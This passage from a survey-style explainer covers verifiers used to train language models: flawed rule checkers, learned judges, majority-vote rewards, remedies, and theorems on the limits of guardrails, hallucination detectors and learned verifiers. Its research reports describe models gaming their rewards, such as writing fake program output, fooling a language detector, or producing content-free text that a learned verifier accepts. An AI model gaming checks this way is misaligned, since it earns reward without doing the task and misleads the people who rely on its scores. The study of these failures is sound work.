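| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain polite opening word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6% | 2.0% |

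Both word-based flaws let a wrong answer earn full reward, but the models responded to them differently. When the polite opening word earned the reward, the models added it and then mostly worked through the sum as usual. Once nearly every response earned a reward, the advantages fell to zero and learning stalled. When the programming word earned the reward, the models wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output, so their answers were almost always wrong.

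Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs with a given feature would have under a perfect verifier. It is positive if those outputs are correct more often than others. The researchers repeated the experiment with 51 three-word phrases on OLMo3-7B. These four illustrate the pattern:

| Share of outputs with the phrase at the start | Conditional advantage | Accuracy after training |
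|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |

A common phrase associated with wrong answers made accuracy collapse, while a rarer one did little harm because it disappeared as the model learned to answer correctly. Phrases associated with correct answers became more common during training, and accuracy levelled off.

The verifier's initial error rate did not reliably predict the damage. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, either too high or too low. It accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than a verifier that accepted near misses on both sides, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. This was probably because it taught the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

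Systematic false negatives usually did less harm. One verifier rejected every correct answer in English, so its false negative rate began near 100%. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to fool the language detector, and both then improved at arithmetic.

Making a flaw unreliable also helped. When the programming word earned a reward only half the time, Qwen and OLMo did not exploit it. A correct answer always earned a reward, so it was the better choice.

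A larger model, OLMo3-32B, showed the same overall pattern, but all these flaws were artificial and the task was narrow. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) instead studies errors already present in a test suite. Gupta and Joshi cite a result of this kind in which faulty MBPP tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems. The amount of wrong code that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. A generator therefore does not always exploit a flaw in its verifier, since it has to find the flaw and be able to reproduce it.

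### Fixed and learned verifiers as training targets

Huang and colleagues compared rules with learned verifiers by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. In the systems that combined the two, a model re-examined the answers that the rules rejected. The table gives the best average accuracy on six benchmarks.

| Verifier used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 41.0% |
| Rules only | 55.0% |
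| Rules and a general-purpose language model | 57.3% |
| Rules and a language model trained to verify | 55.6% |

When only rules checked the answers, accuracy levelled off, and more computation did not close the gap. Adding the general-purpose model recovered some of the rewards lost when the rules rejected correct answers, and training took about a quarter longer.

Huang and colleagues then trained that model to verify. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, it then accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and its precision rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations with this verifier, the generator's reward rose sharply while its accuracy, as judged by GPT-4o, fell steeply. The generator had learned to produce outputs that the verifier accepted even though they had no mathematical content.

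The general-purpose model did not fail this way in training, but it accepted more than 20% of wrong answers under several kinds of deliberate attack. Huang and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to discover these flaws. A stronger one might, so a successful training run with one model doesn't show that a verifier is safe to use with another.

The same study found that *discriminative* verifiers, which give a verdict without writing out reasoning, were much harder to fool. When the researchers trained a generator against one, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct. They suggest that a verifier's written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict.

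Models can also exploit a fixed-rule checker if it tests the wrong property. Helff and colleagues' logic checker accepted lists of labels as if they were general rules. Gupta and Joshi report that when a model trained against this checker, its reward and true performance began to diverge after about 250 steps. Adding the renaming test, which exposes such lists, kept the two almost equal.

### Rewarding agreement

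Some methods reward consistency when no answer key is available. The generator answers a question many times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, most of the answers that differ from it may also be wrong, and the method correctly gives those no reward.

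Training makes the answers more alike, which removes this advantage. If every answer to 23 × 47 becomes 1801, every answer earns a reward, even though the correct product is 1081. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

A small amount of outside checking can prevent much of this. When a system rewarded the majority answer only if Lean also accepted a proof of it, three models did about as well as when they were rewarded for matching the true answers. In one comparison, the averages were 35.40 and 35.56.

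### Which remedies work against which errors

If the checker's errors are random and their rates are known, one can correct the reward r by replacing it with (r − F)/J, where J = T − F. A correct answer earns T on average and a wrong one earns F, so their corrected averages are 1 and 0. When J is small, dividing by it greatly magnifies the noise in individual rewards. The correction also has to come after GRPO compares rewards within the group, because that comparison would otherwise cancel it.

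Xin notes that such corrections use error rates, whereas the effect of a systematic error depends on which outputs it affects. Gupta and Joshi's survey lists what researchers have tested each remedy against:

| Remedy | Errors tested | Result | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting for known error rates | Correct answers rejected for their format | Score rose from 20.4 to 31.2 | Failed when the answer key contained the model's own mistakes |
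| Rechecking answers that rules reject | Natural false negatives | Gain of 2.6 to 2.8 points | The second verifier may accept wrong answers |
| Training a judge on outputs that fooled it | False positives found by a generator | Prevented all eight collapses | A new search found more outputs that fooled it |
| Correcting the answer key | Wrong reference answers | The only remedy that worked in that study | Covers only the answers someone rechecks |
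| Using a perfect verifier every few steps | The planted flaws described above | Prevented stalling when used every ten steps, and collapse when used every two | The model usually kept producing the flawed feature |

Xu and colleagues reported the rechecking result, and their small verifier also made training converge faster. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to work against random, exploitable and other systematic errors alike. Only seven of the 58 studies tested a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each with one task or a few models.

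### Good enough for training, but not for certification

A verifier can be useful for training even if its verdict on a single answer is weak evidence. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and a random half of the wrong ones. Its J is 0.5, so Rad and colleagues' model predicts that training will eventually succeed. But if the generator is right 20% of the time, only a third of the answers that pass are correct. Training combines many verdicts, so a small average difference between the verdicts on correct and wrong answers is enough, but someone certifying a single answer has only one verdict to go on.

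The language-model judge and trained scorer compared earlier have J values of 0.50 and 0.59. If their errors were random, they would train a generator at similar speeds, even though a pass from the scorer is much stronger evidence that an answer is correct.

Researchers have not found a general threshold for how accurate a checker must be to train a model well. On open-ended questions, Lv and colleagues found that a reward model with 75% accuracy trained Qwen2.5-7B almost as well as one with 85%, but one with 65% did much worse. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which judges with 81% accuracy or less made the generator worse than before training. Plesner and colleagues trained models on code with two judges. The best score was 0.871 with the larger judge and 0.704 with the smaller one, compared with 0.900 when the reward came from running tests. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct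 outputs from the models they trained, but a larger share of the outputs the smaller judge accepted was wrong.

A verifier's verdicts can also lose their value as evidence during training. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with near misses, the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer after about 50 steps, so a pass was almost no evidence that an answer was correct. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring a verifier's error rates on the generator's own outputs at both the start and the end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. For the same reason, Lv and colleagues evaluated their trained generators by having GPT-4o and human evaluators compare the responses, rather than by using their best reward model.

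## What theorems say about automatic checkers

Some theorems apply to every possible verifier for a task, whereas a measured error rate describes one verifier on one set of outputs. These theorems rest on idealised assumptions, so whether one limits a real product depends on how well the product fits those assumptions.

### Abstaining on true cases

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no computer program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program will stop or run forever. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Turing's argument to AI systems that may answer "don't know". They call a system *accurate* if all its answers other than "don't know" are correct.

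Suppose A is an accurate system that reads a program, always finishes, and outputs "stops", "runs forever" or "don't know". A programmer can write a program D that runs A on D's own code and then does the following:

- If A outputs "stops", D runs forever.
- If A outputs anything else, D stops.

If A output "stops" for D, D would run forever and A would be wrong. An accurate A therefore never outputs "stops" for D, so D stops. The output "runs forever" would then also be wrong, so A has to output "don't know".

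If a verifier always reaches a verdict and is sound, meaning it never approves a program that runs forever, then it is incomplete, meaning it fails to approve some program that stops. The theorem depends on the verifier always reaching a verdict. A verifier that runs each program and approves it when it stops would approve every program that stops and no others, but a user waiting for a verdict could not tell a slow program from an endless one.

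#### People who trust the checker

Panigrahy and Sharan's main theorem is that an accurate and trusted system cannot have human-level reasoning. A group of people *trusts* a system if they all assume it is accurate. A system has *human-level reasoning* if, whenever a person can prove the solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too. The theorem holds because people who trust A can follow the argument above and conclude that D stops, while A has to abstain.

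The full proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes fail to finish. Its special program takes two inputs, a program P and a record of A's work on P. If the record is genuine and ends with A approving P, the special program runs P on the same two inputs and returns a different result. If A ever approved the special program, then running it on its own code and the record of that approval would require it to return a result different from its own, which is impossible.

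People can solve this problem only because they assume that A is accurate. Someone who doubts this cannot use the argument to prove that D stops, and if A is inaccurate, D may not stop. Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are better reasoners in general. Developers could build a new system that recognises D, but the same construction would produce another program that defeats that system.

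Time limits don't remove the difficulty. Running a program for a trillion steps shows whether it stops within that limit. Panigrahy and Sharan prove that, for any accurate system that doesn't use randomness, a programmer can build a program around the system for which it can't find the answer much faster than by running the program. People who trust the system nevertheless have a short proof that the program won't stop in time. A different system might also find the answer quickly.

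Most verifiers in use are not accurate in this theorem's sense, so it does not apply to them. For example, a language-model judge that accepts a third of wrong answers makes many false claims. Proof checkers come closer to this kind of accuracy if we read a rejection as "don't know".

The theorem also allows a checker to certify many individual programs. D is hard for A because a programmer built it around A's own code, and ordinary software is rarely built that way. A checker can easily prove that a program stops after printing 50 invoices. Yin points out that checking a supplied proof is decidable, meaning that a program can always finish the check with the right verdict. A company could therefore require a proof with every program and reject any program without one. It would lose some good programs, but each one it accepted would have the property its proof established.

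### Filters that must never make a mistake

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, consider filters that must block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one. Suppose a generator can produce any finite string of text. They prove that a perfect filter then exists exactly when some algorithm can decide which strings are forbidden. A list of banned phrases meets this condition. A ban on false statements about whole numbers does not, because no algorithm can decide the truth of every statement that uses addition and multiplication. (For statements that use only addition, one can.)

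If no algorithm can decide which outputs are forbidden, every filter that blocks all forbidden outputs also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. If a filter wrongly blocked only finitely many, a programmer could list those outputs as exceptions, and the corrected filter would be an algorithm that decides which outputs are forbidden.

These infinitely many mistakes may still be rare in practice. Whatever the probability of each output, some finite collection accounts for, say, 99.9% of what the generator produces. A filter could store the right verdict for each output in that collection in a table and block everything else. It would never pass a forbidden output, and it would wrongly block a permitted one at most 0.1% of the time. The theorem therefore sets no minimum on the average error rate. The table is hard to fill in, however, because no single algorithm can do so for every collection.

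Real generators also have a maximum output length, so they can't produce every string and the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. With finitely many possible outputs, a complete table of verdicts exists in principle. But a table for texts of up to 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space, would need more than 10¹⁴³ entries, which is too many to build in practice.

It is sometimes easier to check a program's actions than to predict them from its text. No algorithm can decide from the text of every program whether that program will ever delete a file. However, Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block every deletion and leave everything else alone if it observes each action before it happens and can stop it. Such a monitor doesn't help when the harm lies in the content of a message, because it would have to judge the message before delivering it.

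### Detecting false outputs from true examples

For everyday claims, the main difficulty is getting evidence. Yin notes that no formal procedure can decide whether a claim about the world is true. For example, no computation on the sentence "it rained in Lima yesterday" will show whether it rained. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study what kind of evidence a detector needs.

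Let K be the set of all true statements. The detector doesn't know K, but it has a list of candidate sets, one of which is K. The model under test has a fixed set of outputs, G. The detector receives true statements one at a time, possibly with repeats, and every true statement eventually appears. It can also ask whether a particular statement belongs to a candidate set or to G. After each statement it receives, it guesses whether G contains any false statements. The detector succeeds if all its guesses are correct from some point on.

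Their first theorem states that a detector can always succeed exactly when a learner could *identify* K from the same examples, that is, eventually settle on the right candidate. E. Mark Gold introduced the identification problem in 1967. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) compares the learner to a child who hears mostly correct sentences and has to work out the grammar.

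#### A case where detection is impossible

Suppose the truths are either all the natural numbers or only the numbers from 1 to n, for some n, and the model outputs every number. If all the numbers are true, the model has no false outputs. If the truths end at n, then n + 1 is a false output. An adversary who chooses the order of the examples can defeat any detector:

1. Show the number 1 repeatedly until the detector reports that false outputs exist. It must do so eventually, because otherwise it would fail when 1 is the only truth.
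2. Show 2 repeatedly until the detector reports false outputs again. It must do so eventually, because the truths might be just 1 and 2.
3. Continue with 3, 4 and so on, moving to the next number after each such report.

Every natural number eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model has no false outputs. But the detector reports false outputs infinitely many times, so it never settles on the right answer.

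In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out which collections of candidates allow identification. Each candidate set L must have a *tell-tale*, a finite subset of L that does not fit inside any smaller candidate contained in L, and the learner must have a way to find it. In the example, the set of all natural numbers has no tell-tale, because any finite group of numbers also fits inside 1 to n for a large enough n. According to *Differentially Private Language Generation and Identification in the Limit* (2026), identification is impossible even for the regular languages, sets of strings that very simple machines can recognise.

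#### A case where detection works

Now suppose that each candidate consists of all the positive multiples of some number. Its smallest member is that number, which identifies the set. The detector can keep track of the smallest number m it has seen and look for outputs that are not multiples of m. If the truths are the even numbers, 2 eventually appears and m never changes again. A model that outputs the multiples of 3 then fails when the detector checks 3, while a model that outputs the multiples of 4 passes. Detection is possible for this collection, as Karbasi and colleagues' own theorem implies, although they mistakenly present it as an example where detection is impossible.

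The multiples example also shows one half of the theorem's proof, since a learner that has identified K can search the model's outputs for anything outside K. Karbasi and colleagues prove the other half by turning a detector into a learner, treating each candidate set as if it were a model's output. If a candidate lacks a true statement, that statement eventually appears among the examples and rules the candidate out. If a candidate contains every truth and some falsehoods, the detector eventually reports the falsehoods. The learner picks the first candidate on the list that passes both tests and eventually settles on K.

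#### Generating truths can be easier than detecting falsehoods

In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can learn to generate only true statements under much weaker conditions than it needs to identify the full set of true statements. The result holds for any collection of infinite candidate sets that can be put in a numbered list, even when identification is impossible.

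Suppose the truths are either all the integers or all the integers from −n upwards, for some n. No finite set of examples can rule out the second possibility, so a detector cannot always tell whether a model that outputs every integer makes mistakes. But a generator that outputs only positive integers is always right. Detection is harder here because a detector has to judge whatever the model produces, including doubtful statements that a generator could avoid.

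Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study collections too large to put in a numbered list. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection for which that rate is the lowest any generator can guarantee in the long run. Generators that are allowed some mistakes can therefore handle collections that they otherwise could not.

#### Adding labelled falsehoods

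In Karbasi and colleagues' other theorem, the detector also receives examples of false statements. Every possible statement eventually appears with a correct label, "true" or "false". The detector reports no false outputs until a statement labelled false turns out to be among the model's outputs.

This rule always succeeds. If the truths are the numbers from 1 to 5 and the model outputs every number, the detector will report an error by the time 6 appears with the label "false" and never has to withdraw the report. If all the numbers are true, no such label appears, and the detector's answer of "none" is right from the start.

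The detector eventually finds an error if there is one, but it never confirms that there are none. Even after a million labels without an error, the next one could reveal a false output. The theorem guarantees only that the detector's guesses will eventually be correct, and the user may never know when that has happened.

#### How far this applies to real detectors

Some of the assumptions make the detector's task easier than it is in practice. The examples contain no errors, the detector has unlimited time, and the model's outputs never change. Karbasi and colleagues argue that if detection is impossible even under these conditions, it must be harder still in reality.

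In other ways, the task is harder than a real one. The detector has to handle every candidate set and any order of examples, and a single false output counts as a failure. Real users might be satisfied if fewer than 1% of outputs are false, which they can estimate by checking a random sample. Real detectors can also consult documents or run experiments. The impossibility result therefore does not show that real detectors must perform badly.

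The theorem also concerns whether a model *ever* outputs a falsehood, while a user usually wants to know whether one particular output is true. In Karbasi and colleagues' setting, a checker that accepts only statements that have already appeared among the true examples never accepts a falsehood, but it rejects truths that have not appeared yet.

The positive result requires an enormous set of correct labels, because the set must eventually include at least one of the model's false outputs, whatever they are. Karbasi and colleagues see the result as support for training with human feedback. It does support collecting examples of errors, but human labels are limited in number and sometimes wrong. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many false examples a detector needs and whether it can work when some labels are wrong.

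### Learning a verifier from examples

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how many examples a learner needs to find a good verifier for step-by-step reasoning. The learner starts with a set H of candidate verifiers, one of which is perfect.

A *simple verifier* learns from random solutions, each labelled as correct or with the position of its first wrong step. The learner picks any candidate that agrees with all the labels. Suppose a candidate errs on at least a share ε of solutions. It agrees with n random labels with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, so the chance that any such bad candidate survives is at most |H|(1 − ε)ⁿ, where |H| is the number of candidates. To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

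n = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, about 1,700 labelled solutions are enough for a million candidates, and only about 3,100 for a trillion.

The guarantee covers only new solutions from the same source as the examples. If the verifier rejects a generator's fourth step, the generator will probably change that step and try again. The revised solution no longer comes from that source, and a generator that keeps revising until the verifier accepts a solution may end up with a wrong one.

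On most new problems, a *trustable verifier* must reject every wrong solution, however the generator produced it. Balcan and colleagues consider two ways to learn such a verifier. The table compares both methods with the simple verifier, using a million candidates and the same targets as before.

| Verifier | Training examples | Guarantee | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Random solutions, labelled with any first wrong step | Errs on at most 1% of solutions from the same source | About 1,700 are enough |
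| Trustable, with few correct solutions per problem | Random problems, each with all its correct solutions | On 99% of problems, accepts exactly the correct solutions | About 1,700 are enough |
| Trustable, with many correct solutions per problem | Random problems, each with one correct solution | On 99% of problems, accepts most correct solutions and no wrong ones | Over 250,000 in the worst case |

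A learner that has all the correct solutions to a problem can use them to construct labelled mistakes. At each point in a correct solution, it replaces the next step with each step that no correct solution takes there. If a problem has one correct solution of ten steps, and there are 1,000 possible steps at each point, this gives 9,990 mistakes. Every wrong solution has a first wrong step, which is one of these mistakes, so a verifier that catches them all rejects every wrong solution.

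When the learner sees just one of many correct solutions, it can't assume that a different solution is wrong. Balcan and colleagues' method accepts a solution only if every candidate verifier that agrees with the examples accepts it. Since the perfect verifier is among these candidates, the method never accepts a wrong solution. But in the worst case, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of candidate verifiers instead of its logarithm. As in Karbasi and colleagues' setting, a learner that sees only correct examples has trouble identifying wrong ones.

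Some sets of candidates require fewer examples. Suppose a correct solution may use only certain rules from a list of 20, and the learner doesn't know which. There are about a million possible sets of permitted rules. If the learner accepts only the rules it has already seen in correct solutions, the number of examples it needs depends on the 20 rules rather than on the million sets.

#### How well the assumptions fit

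The formula for simple verifiers gives little guidance for large neural networks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 24 billion possible settings. With the same targets as before, the formula shows that about 1.7 trillion labelled solutions would be sufficient. Far fewer may be enough, since practical verifiers of this size learn from much less data. It is also possible that none of the settings gives a perfect verifier.

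The trustable verifiers have stronger requirements. Someone has to supply reliably correct solutions, and the set of possible steps has to be finite. These requirements suit puzzles with fixed moves. In ordinary language, a step of 20 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10⁹⁴ possible forms. A mathematical problem may also have many valid solutions that no one has written down, and a verifier trained on a list of approved solutions would reject them.

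### Trading wrong acceptances for wrong rejections

In *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), the learner judges solutions one at a time, and after each verdict an expert reveals the first wrong step, if there is one. The solutions can come from any source, including a generator that reacts to earlier verdicts. The learner makes a *soundness mistake* when it accepts a wrong step and a *completeness mistake* when it rejects a correct one.

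Suppose exactly one of a million possible solutions is wrong. The learner has a million candidate verifiers, each of which rejects a different solution. To avoid ever accepting the wrong solution, it has to reject every solution that might be wrong. In the worst case, it rejects 999,999 correct solutions before it identifies the wrong one. If it is allowed one soundness mistake, meaning it can accept a wrong solution once, it can accept everything until the expert points out the wrong solution. That identifies the correct verifier after only one mistake.

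Few sets of candidates show such an extreme difference, but a bound in the paper limits the total for any million candidates:

| Soundness mistakes permitted | Most mistakes of both kinds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 181 |
| No limit | 19 |

With no limit on soundness mistakes, the learner can follow a majority vote of the candidates that have been right so far. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so 19 mistakes are enough to reduce a million candidates to at most one. But for some infinite sets of candidates, allowing one soundness mistake isn't enough to keep the total number of mistakes finite.

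The right number of soundness mistakes to permit depends on how much harm a wrong acceptance does compared with a wrong rejection, just as the right score threshold does.

#### Improving a weak generator

A verifier that checks each step can make a weak generator much more reliable. Suppose a generator has a 10% chance of getting each step right. Without a verifier, it will write a correct ten-step solution about once in 10 billion attempts. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the generator retries each rejected step until it passes, the generator needs an average of ten tries per step, or 100 for the whole solution.

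With a learned verifier, the system returns either a solution or "I don't know". Balcan and colleagues prove a limit, based on the learner's soundness mistakes, on how often the system returns a wrong solution. If the learner never makes soundness mistakes, the system never returns a wrong solution. Completeness mistakes mainly make the system give up more often.

To get the full benefit, developers have to train the verifier interactively with the generator. If they instead use recordings of the generator working with a perfect verifier, the recordings won't show how the generator responds when a correct step is rejected, because a perfect verifier never rejects one. The learned verifier will sometimes reject a correct step, and the generator may then make a kind of error that the recordings don't contain. Balcan and colleagues construct a case in which training on recordings leads to far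 more wrong acceptances than the same amount of interactive training.

These results require an expert who never errs and a set of candidates that includes one that always agrees with the expert. A short program can serve as the expert for a puzzle, but for a legal argument or a medical explanation the expert would be a person, who makes mistakes and has limited time. The guarantee holds even when the generator reacts to the verifier's feedback but, as with conformal factuality, it doesn't carry over to a new subject or a different generator.
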